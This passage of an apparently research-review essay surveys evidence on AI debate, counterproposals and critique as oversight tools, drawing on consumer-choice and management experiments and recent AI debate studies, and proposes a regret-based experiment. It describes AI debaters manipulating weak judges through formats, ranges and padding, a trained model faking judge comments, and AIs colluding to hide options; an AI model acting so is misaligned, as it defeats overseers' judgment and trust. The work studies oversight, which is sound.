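In a debate with a proposer and a challenger, the challenger sees the proposer's plan before presenting its own. If the challenger's plan is better, it uses the same format as the proposer and always wins. If its plan is worse, it uses the other format and wins half the time. The debate therefore rejects every opening plan that is worse than the challenger's, but also half of those that are better. In the 2018 debate proposal, a debater could claim that nobody can rank the two plans. Here, a debater can make them impossible to rank by presenting its own in the other format.

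The overseer can solve the problem in this game by requiring both AIs to use the same format. Piccione and Spiegler study a market where the problem is harder to solve because firms can change their prices as well as their formats. They find that narrow rules meant to make comparison easier can sometimes weaken competition. An AI might similarly respond to a required format by choosing a plan whose drawbacks the format doesn't show.

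### Assistants that allow for what a person can evaluate

Some researchers build people's limits into the AI systems that assist them. Earlier work modeled users who reason imperfectly, for example, or took into account how hard a question is to answer. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, focus on whether the user can evaluate each proposal. Their assistant suggests a series of changes to a plan, each of which the user accepts or rejects. The probability that the user accepts a change is

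P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])).

ΔV is how much the user would value the change, and d is how far the new plan is from the current one. The function g describes how quickly plans get harder to evaluate as d grows, ρ is how much this difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how sharply the user responds to the balance between value and difficulty. The user may reject a large improvement because it is too different from the current plan.

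In one of Zhu and colleagues' illustrations, a change at distance d is worth d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The user would accept a change at distance 1 about 62% of the time, at distance 2 half the time, and at distance 3 only 18% of the time. But the assistant learns the most about ρ from the user's answer at roughly distance 3. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one the user will probably reject. An assistant that only seeks approval therefore learns too little about what the user can evaluate.

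In a simulation, a planner based on this model had five proposals to bring a simulated user to a preferred goal at the end of one of four branches. When evaluation was difficult, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. Two planners that looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5% and 20.0%, and one that always proposed the plan with the highest value never succeeded. When evaluation was easy, the new planner had no advantage. The simulated users followed the same formula that the planner assumed, so real users might benefit less.

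The approach suggests breaking an unfamiliar plan into steps that the judge can evaluate. The software company's board might reject the full bank deal but agree to talk to one bank, then judge the deal once it knows more. However, the assistant in this model is meant to help the user end up with a good plan, while a challenger rewarded for winning a single comparison could use the same model to find the rival plan the judge will most readily accept.

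Work by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggests that people need to see rival plans to find out what they would accept. Their paper, *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, gives the example of a traveler who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much. A planner that follows the request exactly never shows those restaurants, so the traveler rules them out without knowing it.

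Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents that could revise such requests after asking a simulated user questions or showing it plans, receiving at most ten pieces of feedback. In the travel tasks, the same planner found an acceptable plan in 12% of cases with the original request and in 55% with one correct trade-off added. The agents' revisions allowed at most 32% of the plans the user would have accepted, weighted by how clearly acceptable or unacceptable each plan was. The reference revision, with its single trade-off, allowed over 52%.

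The agents mostly asked about preferences. With the same model and the same amount of feedback, showing plans that the request had excluded improved the revisions by 9.7 points out of 100 for one model and 11.2 for another. Revisions scored higher when they let in acceptable plans and kept out unacceptable ones. In a check with 20 people, a majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other. This is fairly good evidence for showing judges a concrete rival plan, though the agents were trying to help the user and weren't competing.

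### Scoring sheets and separate ratings

An overseer can ask the judge to score both plans on the same list of criteria. The best evidence for this comes from Hsee's experiment with 202 students and two CD players. One player had less distortion, and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Only some students learned the range of distortion among players on the market. The table shows the average price the students would pay.

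| | Low distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| No range, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Knew the range, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Knew the range, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Students preferred the low-distortion player when they saw both players, but when they saw only one, they preferred it only if they were also given the range of distortion values. A scoring sheet that gives the best and worst realistic values for each criterion could therefore provide some of the benefit of a rival plan when there isn't one.

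The source of the range matters, though. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a college applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. When students knew nothing about the test, a score of 1,100 got an average rating of 5.1 and 1,400 got 5.8. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Hsee and colleagues expect a wider range to make the same difference seem smaller. An AI that supplied the range could therefore make its rival's advantage look trivial by choosing a wide one, so the judge should get the range from another source.

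A common scoring sheet should also reduce the bias towards shared measures, because every criterion applies to both plans. This is an inference from Slovic and MacPhillamy's results, since they didn't test such a sheet. It wouldn't help with an advantage that isn't listed, so a challenger should be able to propose a new criterion for scoring both plans. Numerical scores also recreate the conditions in which decoys work best, which is another reason to remove dominated plans first.

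The judge could also rate each plan separately before comparing them. This seems a poor remedy on its own, because the students who saw one programmer at a time largely ignored experience. It works better when the judge knows the range of values, as with the CD players. A little evidence also suggests that judges can safely estimate numbers themselves. In a third gamble experiment by Frederick and colleagues, with 511 people, half estimated the chances of winning from the shaded wheels before choosing, and the decoy had no effect on them either.

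These results suggest that the judge should first settle the criteria and their ranges, then rate each plan alone, and only then see the plans together. If the ratings and the comparison disagree, the judge should find out which criterion caused the change. In the programmer experiment, that criterion was experience, and the comparison revealed something useful. If the change came from a one-month difference in a year-long plan, the judge should probably keep the original ratings.

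## Counterplans compared with criticism in management experiments

The students who compared dictionaries and beers only had to choose, but managers usually have to write a plan as well. Since the late 1960s, management researchers have tested two ways of challenging such a plan. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger builds a counterplan on assumptions opposed to the original plan's. In devil's advocacy, the challenger criticizes the plan without proposing another. The experiments compare the two methods quite directly, and their results conflict.

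### How the two methods work

Mason introduced dialectical inquiry in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). He thought a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and that existing methods often failed to do this. He tried dialectical inquiry at a company called RMK Abrasives.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes what happened there. The top executives had split into two camps with nearly opposite views of how to run the company. Mason took ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that each could support either camp's plan. The executives were arguing about assumptions, though they had thought they were arguing about the data. After watching Mason present both sides, they wrote a new plan.

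University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* sets out a later version of the method:

1. One group writes a plan and lists its key assumptions.
2. Another group replaces each assumption with a plausible opposite, looks at the data again in that light, and writes a counterplan.
3. Both groups present their plans to a review group that includes the senior manager, and each probes the other's weaknesses. The review group looks for important assumptions that nobody has mentioned.
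4. Everyone works out a list of assumptions they can all accept, testing the disputed ones where they can, and writes a new plan from that list.

Devil's advocacy is simpler. An appointed critic searches the plan for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material, and the decision-makers then accept the plan, change it or start again.

The software company's sales plan, for example, might assume that growth has to come from new customers. In dialectical inquiry, someone would assume instead that it has to come from existing ones, which could lead them to propose the price rise for large customers. A devil's advocate would ask what evidence there is that new regions contain enough customers, without proposing another plan.

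The fourth step is an important difference from AI debate, where the judge picks a winner. In dialectical inquiry, nobody has to adopt either the plan or the counterplan. Ian Mitroff, who developed the method with Mason, insisted in 1982 that it was a way of learning and inventing new options, not of choosing the best plan from a fixed set.

### When people only read the counterplan

Most of the early experiments left out the debate. Simko describes a 1978 experiment by Cosier and colleagues in which 108 business students each ran a small simulated shop that sold two products. The students set prices, product mix, advertising and promotions in each of eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan alone, some the plan with a critique, some the plan with a counterplan, and the rest no help.

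In all three simulated markets, the students who received the critique made more profit than those who received the counterplan or the expert's plan alone. In two of the three, they also made more than the students who received no help. This is useful evidence because profit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans.

In 1980, Cosier and Aplin mailed a case to planners at United Way, an American charity, and asked them to write a plan. Judges consistently gave low ratings to the plans from people who had received a counterplan, and complained that these plans were too risk-averse. This is odd for a method meant to open up new possibilities, but Simko wasn't surprised, because each planner had worked alone, with nobody to argue with.

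Supporters of dialectical inquiry made much the same criticism of all these experiments. Chanin and Shapiro pointed out that Cosier and Schwenk had given people a plan and a counterplan with no critique of either, whereas in Mason's method each side attacks the other. In 1982 Schwenk added a group that received both a critique and a counterplan. That group and the group with only a critique both did better than the group with only a counterplan. Chanin and Shapiro replied that Schwenk had reinvented an existing method.

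They had a point, because a counterplan without any argument is a weak version of dialectical inquiry. It is also weaker than an AI challenger's counterproposal, which comes with a defense. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that results could depend on the order in which people saw the material, and said this raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had tested both methods.

### Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's experiment

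In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the methods in groups of MBA students who worked on a business case and produced the plans and arguments themselves. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy, and some discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Management academics then rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

According to Simko, groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. So counterplans no longer did worse than criticism when people argued for them instead of just reading them.

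Nobody carried out the recommendations, so the academics who rated them could only judge whether they looked good. Dialectical inquiry requires a group to write out its assumptions and their opposites, which probably makes the final list look more thorough whether or not the recommendations would earn the company more.

Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more ready to accept their group's decision. This is a warning for overseers, because the academics rated these groups' decisions lowest. But acceptance has some value of its own in a company, where the same people may have to carry out the plan.

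Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to find out why conflict helped by comparing each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better than their average member and, by Simko's account, better than their best member too. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than either. Talking until everyone agrees seems to waste much of what the members know, so it is easy to beat.

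### Later tests disagree

Other researchers then compared the two methods in groups. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Valacich and Schwenk had groups solve a case problem, either face to face or through computers (*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, 1995). Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game instead of the written case (*The Boundaries Extended*, 1991).

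| Experiment | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Quality of assumptions | Counterplan |
| Stone and colleagues | Quality of assumptions | Critique |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Number of alternatives considered | Critique |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Quality of the chosen recommendation | Critique |
| Chanin and Simko | Spending on plant and research | Counterplan |

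Stone and colleagues directly contradict the 1986 finding about assumptions. However, their critique groups also took longer to produce a plan, so some of the better assumptions might have come from the extra time.

Chanin and Simko's result is the weakest in the table. They counted higher spending on plant and research as a sign of long-term thinking, but a company can spend heavily on both and still lose money. They also had only four student groups and two groups of managers for each method. Their participants enjoyed the conflict and were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy than with consensus, the reverse of what the 1986 study found. With so few groups, this shows mainly that people don't always dislike structured arguments.

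In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies and Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis. The experiments generally favored devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad also found that results depended on whether participants were active or passive.

The experiments deserve more weight than the field studies on which method is better. Chanin and Shapiro noted that the field studies did not try to compare dialectical inquiry with anything else, so a company that was pleased with its new plan might have been just as pleased after a good critique. Still, the executives in Mason's study had a real disagreement, which most of the students lacked.

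### Why a counterplan might help or get in the way

In Mitroff's account of the method, a counterplan could widen the search because people treat their own assumptions as facts, and seeing a workable plan built on different ones makes them notice that they had a choice. A critic can question an assumption without giving anyone a reason to think the opposite might be true.

Cosier and Schwenk thought a counterplan could also narrow the search. Someone given two contradictory plans may feel they have to choose one, and then accept its assumptions. Someone given a critique knows the plan has problems but has no replacement, so they may go back to the evidence and form their own assumptions. This explanation fits Valacich and Schwenk's finding that critique groups considered more alternatives.

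A counterplan can also repeat mistakes in the plan it opposes. The sales plan and the price rise rest on opposite assumptions about which customers to pursue, but both assume that the company sells its own software. The bank deal requires dropping that assumption, which nobody can reverse because it isn't on the list. So the board could hear the case for both plans and still miss the bank deal. The review group in the Udine version is supposed to catch such omissions, but it has no more help in finding them than a devil's advocate does.

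Reversing everything causes trouble of its own when the original plan is fairly good. Suppose a plan rests on four yes-or-no assumptions, and a plan is better the more of them are right. If the proposer has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

So there is usually something to fix. But a counterplan that reverses all four is better than the original only if the original has at most one right, and the chance of that is

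0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 3%.

If the judge has to pick one of the two plans, the counterplan almost never helps. A critic who finds the one bad assumption does more good. In the last step of dialectical inquiry, the group can avoid this problem by keeping three assumptions from the plan and taking one from the counterplan. A judge who can only pick a winner can't do this, so the successes of dialectical inquiry may not support AI debate with such a judge.

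An AI challenger doesn't need to reverse everything, either. Like a team in a policy debate, it can keep most of the original plan, and if it's rewarded for beating that plan, it should learn to change only the bad assumption. The more worrying problem for AI debate is that a judge with two finished plans stops looking for a third, as Cosier and Schwenk described.

### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

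A devil's advocate argues against a plan because someone assigned them to. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on whether this works as well as sincere disagreement.

In an experiment that began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on how much money the victim should get for pain and suffering. Everyone favored less than $150,000. The messages they received were scripted so that two of the other people always seemed to agree with them. The third also agreed in some groups, but argued for a much larger sum in others. This dissenter always made the same arguments, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

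Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Devil's advocacy seems to have helped people convince themselves they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. In one version participants knew that the devil's advocate disagreed with the assigned position, in another they knew that the advocate agreed with it, and in another they didn't know the advocate's view. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

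Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate didn't differ significantly from each other. This is surprising, because the devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position held the same beliefs as the sincere dissenter and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to argue the position. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, since they can't persuade that person to change position.

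Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar advantage for real disagreement in a study of 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option beforehand or were split two to one, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

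Assigned criticism can still be useful. The devil's advocates in the 1986 experiment were also assigned, and their groups did better than the consensus groups. Nemeth's experiments measured what people thought of after a discussion, and a person can think of many solutions and still choose a bad one.

An AI challenger is much closer to a devil's advocate than to a sincere dissenter, because its training rewards it for opposing the proposer and the judge knows this. The commitment rule strengthens the resemblance, since nobody can persuade a debater to give up its plan. A human judge might therefore find the challenger's arguments easier to dismiss.

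An overseer could try to get closer to real disagreement by asking several AIs separately for plans and holding a debate only between AIs that recommended different ones. This would resemble the split groups in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. The results from Nemeth and colleagues suggest that it might help to tell the judge the AIs disagreed before the debate, but that the benefit could vanish if the judge sees the debate as an assigned performance.

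### Challengers that want to win

The people who wrote counterplans and critiques in these experiments had not been trained to beat an opponent. They were mostly students helping their own group with a case, often for a single session, so they had little reason to raise an objection they knew was wrong. An AI critic trained to win would learn which objections the judge accepts, sound or not. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, won by writing at length. The experiments' support for devil's advocacy therefore applies to AI critics only if they are honest or the judge can check their claims.

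A counterplan protects the judge a little better than criticism alone. If a critic raises a bad objection to the sales plan, the judge can reject a good plan and have no alternative. A challenger that has to propose its own plan exposes that plan to the same kind of attack. Schwenk's 1982 result is some reason to let debaters both criticize and propose a counterplan, since the combination did better than a counterplan alone.

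Simko tested another variation, called dialectical exchange, with undergraduates, MBA students and managers who ran companies in a business game. Two subgroups each wrote a plan and then swapped, so that each had to argue for the other's proposal. The swap was meant to stop people from defending a plan just because it was theirs. These groups performed about as well as groups that used ordinary dialectical inquiry, with much less conflict, and both did better than groups that used consensus.

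Copying this rule for AIs that are rewarded for winning would be a mistake. Each AI would have to argue against its own plan, so its best strategy would be to write a bad one.

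## Experiments in which AI debaters defend answers before a weaker judge

Most of the management experiments used tasks with no right answer, so somebody had to rate how good each plan looked. Researchers who study AI debate avoid this by using questions with known answers. They can then count how often a debater fools the judge, but they rarely ask a debater to come up with a better option.

### Stories the judge can't read

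*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people on multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short quotes, but the judge had not read it. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge could question a single debater, who defended a wrong answer half the time.

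Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. About half of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant withheld relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to reveal. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from language models on the same kind of stories.

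| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated highest. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The result for debaters is encouraging because training would also make them more persuasive.

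However, a debater in these experiments can help just by finding the right quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, including math and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge had all the information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the task came with an article, judges did best if they could read it themselves.

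In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 also did better with debate than with consultancy, whether they started with mainstream or skeptical views. Those with mainstream views gained more.

### Letting the debater choose its answer

In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway. This is the closest their experiments come to an AI making a proposal. The opponent must defend the other listed answer, so it can't look for a better one. Open consultancy works the same way but has no opponent.

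Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, even when it had chosen the wrong answer. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

This trade-off can hide the benefit of an opponent. Suppose an AI chooses the right answer 84% of the time, as it did on the questions where the judge saw everything. Suppose also that judges in open consultancy accept 95% of its right answers and catch 20% of its wrong ones, while judges in open debate accept 88% and catch 50%. (These four percentages are invented.) Overall accuracy is

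- consultancy: 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 83%
- debate: 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 82%

Debate looks slightly worse, even though it catches more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes. If the AI later had a reason to propose bad answers, debate would be much safer.

### Why judge accuracy can mislead

Sudhir and colleagues point out that a method can score well on accuracy without providing any oversight. In their extreme example, OpenTrust, an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The AI they tested chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat most debates on accuracy, even though the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

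They propose measuring how much better an AI does by defending the truth. Run the same question twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and a false one in the other. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p₂ the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₂.

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing from being honest.

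Sudhir and colleagues had AI models debate 100 grade-school math problems, with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. To avoid infinite scores, they used a different scoring formula, which simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂).

| Method | Agent score difference | p₁ − p₂, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
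| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Debate's large lead over consultancy is therefore due in large part to the weakness of consultancy. Debate's lead over a judge working alone is 6 to 9 points. Consultancy was also a weak baseline in the earlier experiments, because a judge who believes every consultant gets exactly 50% right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Michael (2024) said that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

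### A proposer that writes its own answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle instead of working from a list of answers. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

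| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and a simpler prompt cut the third to 7.3. In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no difference. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help on the programming problems, so the benefit there didn't come simply from using more AI.

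The two unsuccessful pairs had critics that were no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Their judges also checked solutions less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

The critic did not write a competing solution. Its critiques could show the judge that a program fails on some input, but a program that works may still be far slower than one that nobody has written.

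The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a similar critic on math problems. A model trained with only the judge's verdicts reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, and one trained with a critic reached 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy held up after its peak with the critic but fell without it, as the model learned tricks such as faking comments from the judge.

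In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions side by side, with no critic. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Counterproposals could have the same problem, although a challenger would at least argue about the differences between the two proposals.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

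In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then choose again. Before the debate, some participants believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions.

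Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Part of the gain from debate may not reflect good judgment, because a debate that only made people doubt their answers and guess would have raised accuracy to 50%, about half of the improvement.

When the researchers combined several people's judgments into a vote, giving more weight to the confident ones, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This result may not carry over to a contest among three or more plans, because votes can then form a cycle in which each plan loses to another, as happened with Alaska, Bali and Hawaii.

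AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. An AI told to believe something may be harder to persuade than a person who is mistaken, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary AI judges.

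*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

Judges may also trust the AI too much from the start. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each participant answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the AI's answer was right on exactly three of them. After talking to the AI, participants got 71% right, less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer.

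Half of the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no reliable overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments did help when the AI was wrong. This agrees with the results of open debate, where an opponent also helped most when the AI was wrong.

In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Some also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. The list didn't improve accuracy (73% right with it and 74% without), and both groups became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

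### Letting the AIs settle their own disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the rule that debaters must defend their first answer. Two AIs that disagree look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker judge decides.

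On 620 disputed questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method, 57.0% when they read independent arguments from both AIs, and 49.2% with debate, which was no better than guessing between the two answers. But the cooperative method's advantage disappeared with stronger judges.

The judges also had little to do, because the AIs nearly always agreed in the end. The judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Someone who always sided with the more accurate AI would have been right 64.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest and warn that both may settle on the wrong answer. An AI rewarded for getting its own plan adopted would have no reason to concede, and two AIs that wanted to hide an option could quickly agree not to mention it.

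### The option that nobody listed

Hardly any of these experiments could show a debater bringing a missing option to light, because of where the competing answers came from.

| Experiment | Source of the competing answers |
|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The researchers took one right and one wrong answer from a question set |
| Kenton and colleagues, open debate (2024) | One AI chose from two listed answers, and its opponent got the other |
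| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic offered no alternative |
| Carro and colleagues | The researchers wrote one true and one false statement |
| Recchia and colleagues | Each question came with two answers, one of them right |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two AIs answered separately, and the researchers kept questions that exactly one got right |

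Jiang and colleagues come close to testing whether debate can expose a better option, because their AIs disagreed without anyone telling them to. But each AI could switch only to the other's answer, and the researchers left out the questions that both AIs got wrong, where a third answer would matter most. The market-making experiments used questions with only two possible answers, and in the 2018 handwritten-digit experiment the honest debater knew the right digit from the start.

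An overseer comparing two plans will often find that neither is the best available. Michael called the question of how to choose between two wrong answers "a little bit underexplored". The experiments are reasonable evidence that an opponent can help a judge reject a wrong answer, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a challenger would have told the software company about the banks.

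### A test that measures regret

Testing whether rival plans expose better options requires tasks where a computer can find the best plan but the judge can't. Suppose a city can fund any combination of 20 projects that fits its budget, and some projects are worth more together than apart. There are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so a program can score them all. The judge reads descriptions of the projects and has time to check only a few facts.

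The proposer earns 1 point if the judge adopts its plan, plus a bonus of 0.2 if that plan uses a particular contractor. The best plan doesn't use this contractor. The proposer therefore has a reason to offer a plan that is sound but not the best, and the judge doesn't know about the bonus. The experiment would have three arms:

1. **Critique.** The challenger can only criticize the plan, and the judge can send it back once for the proposer to revise.
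2. **Counterproposal.** The challenger makes one binding counterproposal, and the judge chooses between the two plans.
3. **Market making.** The predictor's forecast starts from the proposer's plan, and the adversary can bring up any number of others.

The judge can always keep the city's current budget, and every arm gets the same amount of text and computing power. The experiment also needs a control in which a second AI writes a plan without seeing the first and the two AIs don't debate. If this control does as well as the counterproposal arm, the benefit comes from searching for a plan twice rather than from competition.

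Regret has two parts, which the experimenter should report separately:

regret = (best plan − best plan mentioned) + (best plan mentioned − plan chosen),

where each plan stands for its value. The first part is the loss from options that nobody raised, and the second is the loss from the judge's choice. With invented numbers, if the best plan is worth 100 and the proposer opens with one worth 60, the results might look like this:

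| Arm | Best plan mentioned | Plan chosen | Loss from unmentioned plans | Loss from the judge's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Counterproposal | 85 | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Market making | 100 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The judge scored perfectly on the usual measure of accuracy in the critique arm and failed on it in the market-making arm, but the city is better off with the plan from market making. The earlier experiments couldn't show this because the right answer was always on the list, so the first part of regret, the loss from leaving the best option off the list, was always zero.

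To test whether competition favors plans that are easy to compare, the experimenter could vary how much the best plan differs from the proposer's. The two plans would differ by one or two projects in half of the tasks and by most of the projects in the other half. In some runs, the experimenter should also tell the challenger what the best plan is. If the challenger still names a more familiar plan, a failure to search can't explain its choice.

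The AIs should go through training against the judge as well, because models that simply follow a prompt haven't had a chance to learn what wins. The agent score difference can help predict what they would learn, and Sudhir and colleagues note that their approach could extend to answers of different value. Suppose the judge adopts the best plan 80% of the time when the proposer opens with it, and the contractor's plan 60% of the time. The proposer expects 0.8 points from the best plan and 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 from the contractor's, so training should favor the best plan. If the judge adopts the contractor's plan 70% of the time, it earns 0.84 and wins out. In general, the proposer does better with the best plan only if

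log p(best) − log p(contractor's) > log 1.2 ≈ 0.18,

where p is the chance that the judge adopts each plan. The left-hand side is the agent score difference, with adoption in place of belief. It is 0.29 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If regret has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, each arm needs about 390 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two arms. That is easy with AI judges, but human judges would have to make nearly 1,200 judgments across the three arms, more than twice as many as Carro and colleagues collected.

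## Tournaments among AI-generated plans

The debaters in those experiments nearly always argued over two answers. In a tournament, AIs write many proposals, a judge compares them in pairs, and people look mainly at the ones that finish near the top. Having many proposals could reduce the loss from options that nobody raised, since only one proposer has to mention the bank deal. But if the judge ranks the bank deal low, the software company's board may never read about it.

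### Drexler's open agencies

In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argued that people shouldn't hand a large task to a single AI that both plans and acts. He proposed an open agency instead, in which AI models write varied plans on request and people discard most of them. Independent critics help compare the plans. Other AIs then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the work. In his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, people choose the plan with advice from AIs that compete to find problems.

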